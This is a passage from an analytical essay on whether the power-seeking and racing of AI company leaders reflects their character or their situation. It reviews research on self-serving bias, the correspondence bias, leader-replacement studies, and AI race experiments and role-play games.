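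For "Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining" (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave 94 pairs of participants the same file on a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before bargaining for real money over a settlement, each privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the file. In those pairs, the motorcyclist's prediction was on average about $18,600 higher than the driver's, and 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading, the average gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent failed to settle.

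The bonus gave participants a reason to report what they thought, so most were probably sincere. Knowing which side they were on had changed how they read the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein's "Explaining Bargaining Impasse" (1997) describes a follow-up in which participants were warned about the bias. After the warning, they were better at guessing the other side's prediction but did not correct their own. An AI leader could likewise be quick to see self-interest in a rival's talk of safety and miss it in his own.

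The order in which people learn things matters for the founders too, because a belief is less suspect if someone formed it before it benefited them. Altman wrote of his fear of Google's control before OpenAI existed, which counts in his favour, though he proposed a rival project in the same email. Amodei came to doubt OpenAI while he was one of its senior people and had reason to think well of it. He gave up that position when he left, but he also gained a company of his own.

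Leaders also have to persuade investors, recruits and officials. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea in "Deception and Self-Deception" (2019). In two experiments, 688 people took a demanding test, and the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone privately estimated their performance before any persuading began, and those expecting to persuade were more overconfident than the rest. The researchers then gave participants imprecise feedback, which raised some people's confidence by chance, and those people were later more persuasive.

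The same two researchers, working with Egon Tripodi, found a similar effect outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions where organisers assign sides at random. "Self-Persuasion" (2022) reports that debaters came to believe factual claims that helped their side and grew more confident in its case. The effect persisted after an hour of hearing both sides' arguments, and also when the payment for accuracy was ten times higher. It was smaller than in laboratory studies, however. These debaters had argued their side for only a short time, whereas the head of an AI company may argue for the same side every day for ten years, and becomes rich if people agree.

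None of these researchers studied AI leaders, and a leader's belief that a rival is reckless may be biased and still true. But the experiments weaken Cowen's advice to believe the leaders. A leader may sincerely believe that his company should win, yet believe it partly because the company is his.

### A personal belief about other people

The conviction view is hard to classify as either character or situation. The belief is the leader's own, and someone else in her job might judge the same rivals differently. Cowen does, since he would like all the companies to finish roughly level. But the belief is about the rivals, who are part of her situation. If they left the race or proved trustworthy, she would lose her reason for seeking control. Investors and competition may also have strengthened the belief by rewarding her for defending it, just as Lieberman's foremen came to favour management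 after their promotion.

One warning sign would be a leader who keeps concluding that he should be in charge even as his rivals change. Musk feared DeepMind in 2016 and OpenAI in 2023, though he might have been right about both.

Leaders may be unable to separate these motives in themselves. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer told Altman that OpenAI's early history looked like the work of "an incredibly ambitious young man" positioning himself to build a transformative technology, and asked what his personal reason was. Altman replied that making AGI a force for good would be one of the most "exciting, interesting, impactful, positive things anybody could ever do".

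## Do observers read too much character into conduct?

Outsiders have even less evidence of a leader's motive than the leader does. They have to infer it from the leader's conduct, often relying on a journalist's or a rival's account. Psychologists have tested such inferences since the 1960s, mostly by asking students to judge strangers. The experimenters order someone to do something, or assign a role by lot, and then ask observers what the conduct reveals about the person. Because the experimenters caused the conduct, they can check whether observers wrongly attribute it to character.

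### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 Duke University students a short exam answer that either defended or criticised Fidel Castro's Cuba. Some read that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the exam question had dictated it. Each student then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

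The estimates averaged 60 for the defence and 17 for the criticism when the writer had a choice, and 44 and 23 when the writer had none. Someone who follows instructions reveals little about his own opinions, so the last two figures should have been close together.

Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had missed the instructions, so they repeated the study with 97 students, presented the text as a debating speech, and asked how much choice the debater thought he had. The students understood that he had very little, but still made the same inference. Some had first written an assigned speech themselves, but this made no consistent difference. In a third experiment, 121 men heard a recorded speech for or against racial segregation, from a speaker who had received a list of ready-made arguments.

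The table shows how far apart observers placed speakers who took opposite sides. The Castro scale runs from 10 to 70 and the segregation scale from 15 to 105.

| Speech | Gap when the speaker chose the side | Gap when someone else chose it | Share of the gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 42 | 21 | 50% |
| Castro, debate | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Segregation, northern speaker | 52 | 30 | 57% |
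| Segregation, southern speaker | 52 | 25 | 49% |

Taking away the speaker's choice thus roughly halved the inference. The observers allowed for the situation, but too little. The size of their error is hard to judge because the speakers still chose their own words, and a reluctant speaker might have argued less well. Jones and Harris accepted this and expected the effect to disappear if a speaker merely read out a prepared text.

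The students disagreed most about the writers who had been ordered to defend Castro. Some took the defence as the writer's real opinion, while others dismissed it almost entirely. Observers face the same conflict between conduct and circumstances when a leader does something surprising under heavy pressure, so we should expect their opinions of that leader to vary widely too.

The basic result is one of the most reliable in psychology. In "Many Labs 2" (2018), Richard Klein and a large international team repeated 28 published findings, about half of which held up. Their version of the essay study was about the death penalty and had more than 7,000 participants. Readers' estimates of the writers' views differed by about 1.8 standard deviations between the two assigned sides, the largest effect in the project. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen reader of the supportive essay would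 give a more supportive estimate than a randomly chosen reader of the opposing essay about nine times in ten.

### Roles handed out by lot

Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz studied judgements of ability in "Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes" (1977). They paired Stanford students for a quiz and randomly chose which of them would ask the questions and which would answer. Each questioner wrote ten difficult questions on subjects of their choice, and the contestant typically got four right. Almost anyone would look knowledgeable as the questioner. But when contestants rated both players' general knowledge on a scale where 50 meant an average student, they gave the questioner 67 and themselves 41. Observers who watched a re-enactment gave the questioner 82 and the contestant 49.

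Gibbins and Walker (1996) suggested in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect* that the contestants may only have been modest. Modesty can't explain the observers' ratings, though, because the observers were not judging themselves. In *Warmth and Competence in Interpersonal Comparisons*, Terache, Demoulin and Yzerbyt found the pattern again among contestants in three experiments and observers in two. The questioners did not share the illusion, perhaps because they knew how they had picked their questions.

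In "How Work Roles Influence Perception" (1985), Ronald Humphrey set up a simulated office and made some volunteers managers and others clerks, using a procedure they all knew was random. The managers did the more skilled work and directed the clerks, who had repetitive jobs and little freedom. Afterwards the managers rated their fellow managers above the clerks on leadership, intelligence and assertiveness, and the clerks also rated the managers above their fellow clerks. Chief executives aren't chosen at random, so some of the ability that observers see in them is probably real.

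In "The Illusion of Leadership" (2001), Roberto Weber, Colin Camerer and two colleagues studied how groups assign credit and blame. Each member picked a number, and everyone's earnings depended partly on the lowest number picked. The group earned the most if everyone chose high, but one cautious member who chose low could reduce the others' earnings. After a few rounds, a randomly chosen leader made a short speech urging everyone to choose high. Pairs usually succeeded and large groups usually failed, as they had in earlier experiments without leaders. The participants nevertheless credited the leaders of the pairs and blamed the leaders of the large groups.

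Group size matters because a larger group is more likely to contain someone cautious. If each member has a one in ten chance of being cautious, the chance that a group has no cautious member is 81 per cent for a pair but only 39 per cent for a group of nine. The leader's speech would have to offset that difference.

Observers of AI leaders could make a similar mistake. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, extra rivals can lead the same team to take fewer precautions. An observer who overlooked the rivals might blame the leader's recklessness.

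Samuel Swift, Don Moore and two colleagues tested experienced professionals in "Inflated Applicants" (2013). They asked university admissions staff to assess fictional applicants, and showed them each applicant's grades and the average grade at that applicant's college. The staff favoured people from colleges that gave everyone high marks. Business executives choosing managers for promotion made a similar error, preferring those whose jobs had made good results easy to achieve. The researchers also found the same preference in tens of thousands of real applications to American business schools. Graduates of lenient colleges may be better in ways that the records don't show, but that can't explain the experimental results, because the researchers controlled the information in the experiments.

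Swift's evaluators had the relevant facts and judged people for a living, so expertise offers little protection against this error. However, Ross, Humphrey, Weber and Swift all had people judge ability, leadership or performance, not whether anyone wanted power. The essay experiments had people judge attitudes, which are more like motives than general knowledge is, so they may be the better guide to judgements of motive, despite their artificial setting.

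### Why observers allow too little for the situation

Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, argue that the bias has several causes. One is that observers often cannot see the situation. A film of a hostage denouncing his country may not show the gun. When a chief executive announces a bigger data centre, the audience sees her on a stage but not the creditors, the board or the engineer who threatened to leave.

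Observers who know about a pressure may still underestimate its force. Gilbert and Malone cite a 1980 study by Steven Sherman, in which nearly three-quarters of students predicted they would refuse an experimenter's request to write an essay against their opinions. When experimenters actually make this request, very few refuse. Someone who expects most people to refuse will think anyone who complies must be unusual.

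Allowing for a person's situation also takes effort. Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull showed people a silent video of a nervous-looking woman, with subtitles that gave the topics she was discussing. Some viewers saw embarrassing topics, such as her sexual fantasies, and others saw dull ones, such as her hobbies. Viewers who could concentrate allowed for the embarrassing topics when they judged whether she was an anxious person. Viewers who had to memorise the topics while watching did not, even though they were memorising the information they needed. Most people are also doing something else when they form an opinion of a leader, so they may fail to allow for the leader's situation.

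Knowing about the situation can even make the bias worse. In 1976 Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel showed a silent film of a woman being interviewed. Viewers who learned only afterwards that she had been discussing sex judged her a less anxious person than viewers who thought the subject was politics, presumably because they blamed the topic for her nerves. Viewers who learned beforehand that the topic was sex judged her a more anxious person. They expected to see anxiety and saw more of it than the topic could explain. Similarly, someone who expects AI leaders to grab power may interpret a routine meeting with a minister as an attempt to do so.

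If observers misjudge character because they lack information or attention, clearer information should help. A later paper, *Correspondence Bias*, links the bias to the difficulty people have telling a fund's own performance from the market's when they invest real money. It also reports that making information about the situation easier to process reduces the bias in the people most prone to it.

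### How much of the inference is a mistake?

These experiments can't show how often people misjudge one another in ordinary life, because psychologists design them around situations whose power people underestimate, which produce interesting results. Gilbert and Malone make this point and add that underestimating a situation can also lead observers to read too little character into conduct. Observers who expect most people to defy an order will give too little credit to the few who do, because they think anyone would have done the same.

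In "The Actor–Observer Asymmetry in Attribution" (2006), Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies and found almost no difference, on average, between how people explain their own conduct and how they explain other people's, with estimates between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations. His result challenged a broader version of the claim. Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett had proposed in 1971 that people explain their own conduct by the situation and other people's by character, and the idea had become textbook knowledge.

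Some of Malle's exceptions resemble the case of leaders. The asymmetry appeared in explanations of bad events and reversed for good ones. It also appeared when the researchers had portrayed the person as highly unusual. Many people disapprove of power-seeking, and journalists like to portray the heads of AI companies as extraordinary, so a leader and his critics may well explain his conduct differently, even though actors and observers in general do not.

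Malle's result is compatible with the essay experiments. He compared how people explain their own conduct with how they explain other people's, while Jones and Harris studied what observers infer about a stranger's attitude from something he had to do. Observers could draw too strong an inference from required behavior even if they had no general preference for explaining conduct by character.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue that even the essay inference can be rational. They say psychologists have judged observers by too strict a standard, which treats a situation as either forcing an act completely or not at all. Real situations make an act more likely without guaranteeing it, and an observer rarely knows by how much. Going along with the situation is therefore some evidence of a matching disposition, and observers should take it into account.

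Suppose, for illustration, that one student in ten supports Castro and that all students would write a defence of him if told to. The essay is then no evidence of its writer's views, and the chance that the writer supports Castro stays at 10 per cent. But suppose an observer thinks only a quarter of opponents would obey, which is roughly what Sherman's students predicted about themselves. Out of 100 students, the observer would expect essays from 10 supporters and 22.5 opponents, and so would put the chance that the writer is a supporter at 31 per cent. The observer's reasoning is correct, but the estimate is too high because more opponents obey than the observer believes.

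In the quiz experiment, observers' belief about the questioner may even have been roughly right. *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, by Walker, Christenfeld and Vul, reports five studies in which observers' judgements fitted unbiased reasoning and matched the questioner's real advantage surprisingly well. The quiz is therefore weak evidence that observers ignore roles. These findings are less reassuring about how people judge leaders. Most people have played a quiz and can guess how much it helps to set the questions, but few have negotiated with investors who might withdraw or faced a government that could stop their sales.

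The claim that has held up is narrower than the phrase "fundamental attribution error" suggests. When someone acts on orders, observers readily infer that the person's attitude matches the act. They also tend to credit or blame individuals for results that a role or a group's size helped to produce. But they do take account of pressures they can see and understand. They are therefore most likely to misjudge a leader when the pressure is hidden or outside their experience, as much of the pressure on the head of an AI company is.

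### Excuses, and situations people choose

Observers can also attribute too much to the situation. In a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland, supervisors who had watched a worker closely attributed his honest work too much to their own monitoring, and so underrated his honesty. Krull later found that people who set out to understand a situation first draw conclusions about the situation and, if they are busy, fail to adjust for the person's character. Someone who studies AI companies to learn about competition could easily make this mistake and take one founder's personal choice as proof of how intense the competition is.

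Leaders have an interest in encouraging observers to blame circumstances for bad results. In "Attributions in the Board Room" (1983), James Bettman and Barton Weitz studied the letters in companies' annual reports. Companies blamed outside causes, such as the economy, for bad results more often than they credited outside causes for good ones. They were not necessarily being dishonest, since managers who expected to succeed might sincerely look outside the company for what went wrong. But leaders would say that the market forced their decisions whether or not it had.

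Employees, investors and political supporters may be willing to believe a leader who says competition left no choice. The psychologist Thomas Pettigrew proposed in 1979 that people blame circumstances when members of their own group behave badly, but blame character when outsiders do the same. Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies in 1990 and found only limited support for the full pattern, although people did often favour their own side. An observer's sympathies are therefore a poor guide to whether the leader's claim is true.

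Another problem is that leaders choose many of their situations. The usual rule is not to infer a disposition from conduct that the situation already explains. This rule works in experiments because researchers assign the situations at random, but Gilbert and Malone point out that it can fail outside the laboratory. They give the example of banking, which demands formal clothes and a preoccupation with money. Formal people who care about money are probably also more likely to become bankers, so an observer who attributed all of a banker's formality to the job would often be wrong.

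A job that requires people to pursue power may attract people who want power. Humphrey's managers did not choose to be managers, while Musk and Altman each wanted to be chief executive of OpenAI.

Evidence that observers are biased cannot show that a particular leader has no power motive. If observers tend to see a power motive in everyone who runs an AI company, their opinion of one chief executive is weak evidence, because they would have thought much the same of someone without the motive. They could still be right about him. Finding out would require evidence about the man himself, such as what he did in other posts or when he was not under pressure.

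### Reading every act as bad faith

A low opinion of a leader becomes much harder to correct once an observer can use it to explain both good and bad conduct. In "The Belief System and National Images" (1962), for example, the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed more than 3,500 public statements about the Soviet Union by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Dulles tended to see Soviet hostility as declining when he also judged the country to be weak or frustrated, but his general opinion of it hardly changed.

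In 1956 Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic weakness and said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. He took Soviet aggression as a sign of what the country was like, but attributed Soviet concessions to American firmness or the country's difficulties.

Dulles may well have been right about the troop cut, since the Soviet economy needed workers and its military planners were turning towards nuclear weapons. He also had diplomatic reasons to sound unimpressed in public. But his reasoning was weak because he would have taken an increase in troops as confirming his opinion and did not count a reduction against it, which left him unable to tell a sincere Soviet concession from a forced one.

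Dulles gave too much weight to character when he explained hostile acts and too much to circumstances when he explained friendly ones. Critics of an AI leader can do the same by treating fast progress as a sign of ambition and a call to slow down as a tactic. Admirers can do the reverse, treating the call to slow down as a sign of conscience and the fast progress as a response to competition.

### Having to justify a judgement

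Philip Tetlock tested a partial remedy in "Accountability: A Social Check on the Fundamental Attribution Error" (1985). He repeated the essay experiment with essays for and against affirmative action, and told some participants that they would have to justify their impressions of the writer. Those who learned this before reading the essay made much more allowance for the writer having to argue an assigned position. Those who learned it only afterwards were as biased as participants who never had to justify anything. Expecting to explain themselves apparently helped people take in the evidence more carefully, but did not lead them to revise impressions they had already formed.

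Most people form an impression of a well-known leader long before anyone asks them to defend it, so this remedy comes too late for them. In "Accounting for the Effects of Accountability" (1999), a review of later research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they do not know what their audience believes, and when that audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and sound reasoning. People who know their audience's opinion often just move towards it. An outside investigator who must explain a finding about a chief executive to strangers might therefore judge more carefully than a columnist whose readers already dislike the executive.

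## Would a different leader in the same position act the same way?

An observer can also ask what somebody else would have done in the leader's post. Fred Greenstein's *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967) calls this question actor dispensability. If most of the people who could have held the post would have done the same thing, we don't need the leader's personality to explain the act, even if the act was important. President Roosevelt's decision to build an atomic bomb changed history, but another president who feared a German bomb might well have made the same decision.

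Greenstein suggested imagining how "other available actors" would have behaved in comparable circumstances. For a chief executive, those are the people the board might realistically have appointed. This limits what the test can show. If a board would only ever appoint ambitious people, every available substitute might seek control. The leader would then be dispensable even though ambition explained much of the conduct.

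### Imagining a substitute

In Greenstein's view, as the political scientist Stephen Benedict Dyson explains it, leaders are interchangeable in routine decisions and in extreme emergencies. When the "room is on fire", a phrase Dyson takes from Robert Jervis, everyone runs. Personality matters in the wide range of situations between these extremes, where a leader has several reasonable options.

Jervis spent much of his career showing how leaders' beliefs affect foreign policy, but in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013) he doubted that anyone could easily prove the effect. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo summarise the essay in a tribute that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. They report that Jervis found problems even in well-designed comparisons, and concluded that we cannot clearly infer that differences between the presidents since the Cold War did much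 to shape American foreign policy. Byman and Pollack's *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (2001) had argued from five case studies that individuals do matter in international affairs.

Scholars can disagree about what a different leader would have done even when that leader is well documented and only one decision is in question. George W. Bush invaded Iraq in 2003, and many scholars believe that Al Gore, who narrowly lost the 2000 election, would not have done so. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* takes that view. Frank Harvey argued the opposite in a book that, according to *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, examined Gore's personality, outlook and likely advisers and concluded that he would probably have felt compelled to follow the same path. Elizabeth Saunders replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that Harvey had neglected what kind of war Gore would have considered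 fighting, which might have affected whether Gore went to war at all.

Comparing a leader with a real successor requires less speculation, but the successor faces a different situation. Reviewers in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, raised this objection to Saunders's own book, *Leaders at War*. Lyndon Johnson faced different choices in Vietnam in 1965 than John F. Kennedy had two years earlier, so differences between the two men may not explain why they acted differently.

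No one assigns leaders to posts at random. Voters may choose a more aggressive president because the country faces a new threat, and a board may appoint a cost-cutter because money is short. Because the leader and the circumstances change together in such cases, it is hard to tell which of them changed the policy.

In November 2023, OpenAI came close to testing whether a different leader would act the same way. Its board dismissed Altman and soon made Emmett Shear interim chief executive. That September, Shear had written that if AI was developing at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. He held the post for about three days before Altman returned. The staff who threatened to leave were demanding Altman's return, and Shear never had time to set a pace they could object to, so the episode doesn't show whether the company would have tolerated a slower leader.

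### Safe and Unsafe choices in a two-player race

Experimenters can put different people in the same position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to act as a company racing another for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half.

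Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more right away. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

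Only winners and players who tied risked a setback. Their chance of one was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything she had earned in the race.

These rules made a small lead very valuable. In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, she would win the whole prize, and her expected earnings would rise to about 99 even in the most dangerous group. But if both players always chose Unsafe, they would tie and expect to earn far less in that group.

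| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings from one Unsafe choice against a Safe rival | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices participants made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. To measure those attitudes, they had participants pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, but the picks did not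 predict how people raced. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after the early results had departed from their model, and found more Unsafe choices in that group.

The researchers then explored the data for other patterns. In their main analysis, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about two-thirds of the time after an Unsafe one.

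Race position had a less consistent effect. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than players who were ahead. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were no less likely than those behind to choose it again, so the paper's title overstates the result. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand, the effects of the rival's move and of race position both fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Even so, both predicted players' choices better than the gambles did.

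Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, although this link weakened once the researchers accounted for how the race had developed. Because the rival had not yet acted, the first choice must reflect something the player brought to the game, perhaps a competitive streak or a guess about the opponent. Disposition may therefore play a part, but the researchers did not measure participants' power motive, and the game offered little to anyone who had one because the winner gained money but no authority over the loser.

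The experiment supports the situational view up to a point. The participants had no AI company to defend, yet they chose the risky option more than half the time when a small lead could win the prize. However, every participant had a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. People in identical positions also chose differently, and the rival's moves, race position and the other measured factors together explained only a little of the variation. The participants were also people playing online for a few pounds, not the people who would be available to replace the head of an AI laboratory.

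### Playing the part of a company or a country

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, attracts players who know more about the subject. Its designers hoped, in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), that such games would help people explore plausible futures and spot important decisions. Two teams usually play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team divides up its research effort, then devises and commits to two other actions before learning what the other teams have done. A facilitator then decides what happens.

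*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about AI. The rest were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people, from think tanks, university courses, insurance companies and elsewhere, including four games for AI companies. In at least ten of the 43 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance.

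When all research was public, the companies "almost always" raced each other, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count the games in which this happened. In most games, governments also backed companies as their proxies, and in a large minority, governments raced each other directly. Every team tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data, which is power-seeking in the structural sense. Company teams tended to stress safety when they spoke to governments and then often neglected it internally.

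The link with public research is surprising, because in Gan's model immediate publication removes the reason to race. In the game, several teams could build on a published breakthrough and still compete to make the next one first.

Players had no real investors to satisfy, and any power they won disappeared when the game ended. That such varied groups still raced so often is some evidence that different leaders in the same position would act alike. But the rules encouraged racing, because teams had formal conditions for victory and the designers deliberately built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

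The players may also have done what they thought a chief executive would do. If so, the games are better evidence of what people expect from the role than of how they would behave in it. But the facilitators noticed a limit to this kind of acting, as even American players found it hard to switch quickly from portraying a president of one party to portraying one of the other. Something of themselves, or of the role they had just played, still affected how they acted.

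### Leaders who died in office

Tolstoy thought individual leaders were unimportant, a view the economist Benjamin Jones presented as one side of the debate in a lecture reported in *Prof. Ben Jones asks, 'Do leaders matter?'* (Murrill, 2008). Jones and Benjamin Olken had tested that view in "Do Leaders Matter?" (2005) by studying the replacement of 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents after the Second World War. Countries often replace a leader because the economy is doing badly, which makes it hard to tell what the new leader changed, but the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has much less to do with the economy.

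Jones and Olken compared economic growth in the years before and after each leader's death. Both good and bad leaders die in office, so the average change could be zero even if leaders mattered a lot. So they tested whether growth changed by unusually large amounts in either direction, and it did. By their estimate, a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five leaders in six) adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

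The effect came from the deaths of autocrats. In China, for example, income per person grew by about 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 6.4 per cent a year after his death in 1976. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect on growth when democratic leaders died. This fits the idea that character matters more where fewer people can stop a leader, although democratic leaders might still have affected things other than growth.

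Growth is a poor measure of the pursuit of power, since a ruler who craves power and one who dislikes it could have the same economic policy. Jones and Olken's "Hit or Miss?" (2009) is closer to the subject. It compares assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Once someone has fired, whether the leader survives is largely a matter of luck. Countries under autocrats were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after a successful attempt than after a failed one.

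If the office alone determined how tightly a ruler clung to power, killing him should have made little difference, so the 13-point gap between successful and failed assassinations suggests that the individual matters too. But the gap measures more than the dead man's character, because an assassination also breaks up the alliances around a ruler, and a ruler who survives an attempt may become harsher.

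### Managers who changed companies

Researchers can also follow the same person from one post to another, as Kelley advised observers to do. In "Managing with Style" (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tracked about 500 senior managers who had worked for at least two companies, across roughly 600 large American firms. If both of a manager's companies buy more businesses while she is there than they do under other managers, the habit is probably hers.

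After Bertrand and Schoar accounted for lasting differences between companies, they found that who the managers were explained, on average, a little over four more percentage points of the variation in company policies. The managers mattered most for decisions about acquisitions, diversification, dividends and cutting costs. Managers with business degrees were on average more aggressive, and those from older generations were more cautious.

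Companies did not choose these managers at random, however. A board that wants to buy other businesses may hire someone known for doing so. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce found in "Managers with and without Style" (2013) that when a chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans, such as death, illness or normal retirement, company policies changed no more than usual. Policies changed a great deal when boards had more say in the timing, as in a dismissal. Boards seem to decide on a new direction and then find someone whose style suits it.

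The two studies are compatible if managers have different styles and boards choose among them. Replacing an aggressive chief executive would then change little if the board still wanted aggression, because it would appoint another.

In *Indispensable* (2012), Gautam Mukunda argued that the effect of replacing a leader depends on how thoroughly an institution screens its candidates. Political parties and large companies filter out unusual people over long careers, so those who reach the top are much alike. Leaders who bypass the screening can be unusually good or unusually bad. In historians' rankings of American presidents, Mukunda found that those with little experience of high office, such as Abraham Lincoln, appear more often at the extremes. There have been few presidents, and historians' judgements are open to dispute. The argument is still relevant to AI, because founders such as Musk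 and Amodei did not climb a company's ranks to run their laboratories. Their characters may therefore differ more than those of two heads of an old bank.

### How much of a leader's effect is luck?

Most research on the importance of chief executives measures profits. Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor studied 167 large American companies over 20 years for "Leadership and Organizational Performance" (1972). They attributed 14.5 per cent of the variation in profit margins to changes of leader, less than to the industry or to the company itself. The Strategist says that attempts to measure leadership in companies and laboratories have sometimes produced figures of 10 or 15 per cent.

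Markus Fitza objected in "The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects" (2014) that such methods attribute the effects of luck to leaders. Suppose a company's profits rise and fall at random for 20 years, during which four chief executives serve five years each. Some will have better years than others by chance. A method that compares their averages will attribute about 3/19 of the company's ups and downs, or 16 per cent, to people who had no influence. (The fraction is the number of leaders minus one, divided by the number of years minus one.) If these ups and downs make up half of all the variation among companies, the chief executives will seem to explain 8 per cent of the total. Fitza concluded that the effects reported for real chief executives were hard to distinguish from chance, and that their true influence might account for only about 5 per cent of the variation.

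Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in "Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance" (2017). They used a multilevel model, which estimates how much leaders' averages would differ through luck alone and attributes only the variation beyond that to the leaders. If luck moves a company's profits by 10 points in a typical year, five-year averages should typically vary by about 4.5 points, so only a wider spread would be evidence of a leader effect. They found an effect well above chance. In a reply the same year, Fitza maintained that the effect was still mostly chance.

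Quigley and Graffin's method handles simple luck well, but a boom that lasts for most of one person's tenure can still look like skill. This dispute matters less for decisions than for results, because a chief executive may have good profits by luck but demands a majority of the board seats deliberately. Bertrand and Schoar's evidence on company policies is therefore more relevant to leaders' conduct than any estimate of leaders' effect on profits, although they did not study attempts to gain control either.

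### Why leaders can race alike and still differ over control

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. In the online experiment and in *Intelligence Rising*, a rival's progress directly threatened what a player could win, and people with varied backgrounds often responded by speeding up. Individual managers and rulers made more difference where others left them room to choose, as with acquisitions or a dictatorship's economy. In Dyson's terms, deciding to keep up with a rival is closer to the burning room, whereas a leader deciding how many directors to appoint has several reasonable options.

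How fast a company moves is also largely separate from who controls it. A laboratory can move quickly under a chief executive whom the board can dismiss, or under one who holds most of the votes. Customers and investors who punish delay have little reason to insist that the chief executive have that much control. In 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed more money, but not on who should be in charge. Another founder in Musk's place might have pushed just as hard for speed and accepted one vote among several.

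Neither the experiment nor the role-plays could have revealed such a difference. The online players chose only how to develop their technology, and in *Intelligence Rising* two or three people usually ran each team. A better test would measure people's power motive, put them in racing teams, and let any member pay to take sole charge. If the motive predicted who paid but not how fast the teams went, the job would explain the racing and character would explain much of the demand for control.

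Comparing real companies is harder, because a leader does not always have the control he wanted. Hassabis runs his laboratory inside Google and has less formal independence than Amodei. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, and that Google had refused. According to the newspaper, DeepMind's founders had argued that a single company should not control such powerful AI. A leader could have made that argument because he wanted more power or because he sincerely distrusted his employer.

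## Which actions can tell the explanations apart?

An action is evidence of a leader's motive only if leaders with one motive would be more likely to take it than leaders with another. DeepMind's request for more autonomy is not such evidence, because leaders with different motives would be equally likely to make it. Kelley's work on attribution offers a way to look for more informative actions.

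### Three comparisons and a discount

In "Attribution Theory in Social Psychology" (1967), Kelley argued that people look for causes roughly as scientists do, by checking what varies along with the effect. He named three comparisons: consensus (what others in the position do), distinctiveness (whether the person acts this way only in that position) and consistency (whether the person keeps acting this way). Suppose a chief executive demands a majority of the votes. If few other chief executives demand one, but she has done so at every company and never drops the demand, the cause probably lies in her. If they all demand one and she never did before, it probably lies in the job.

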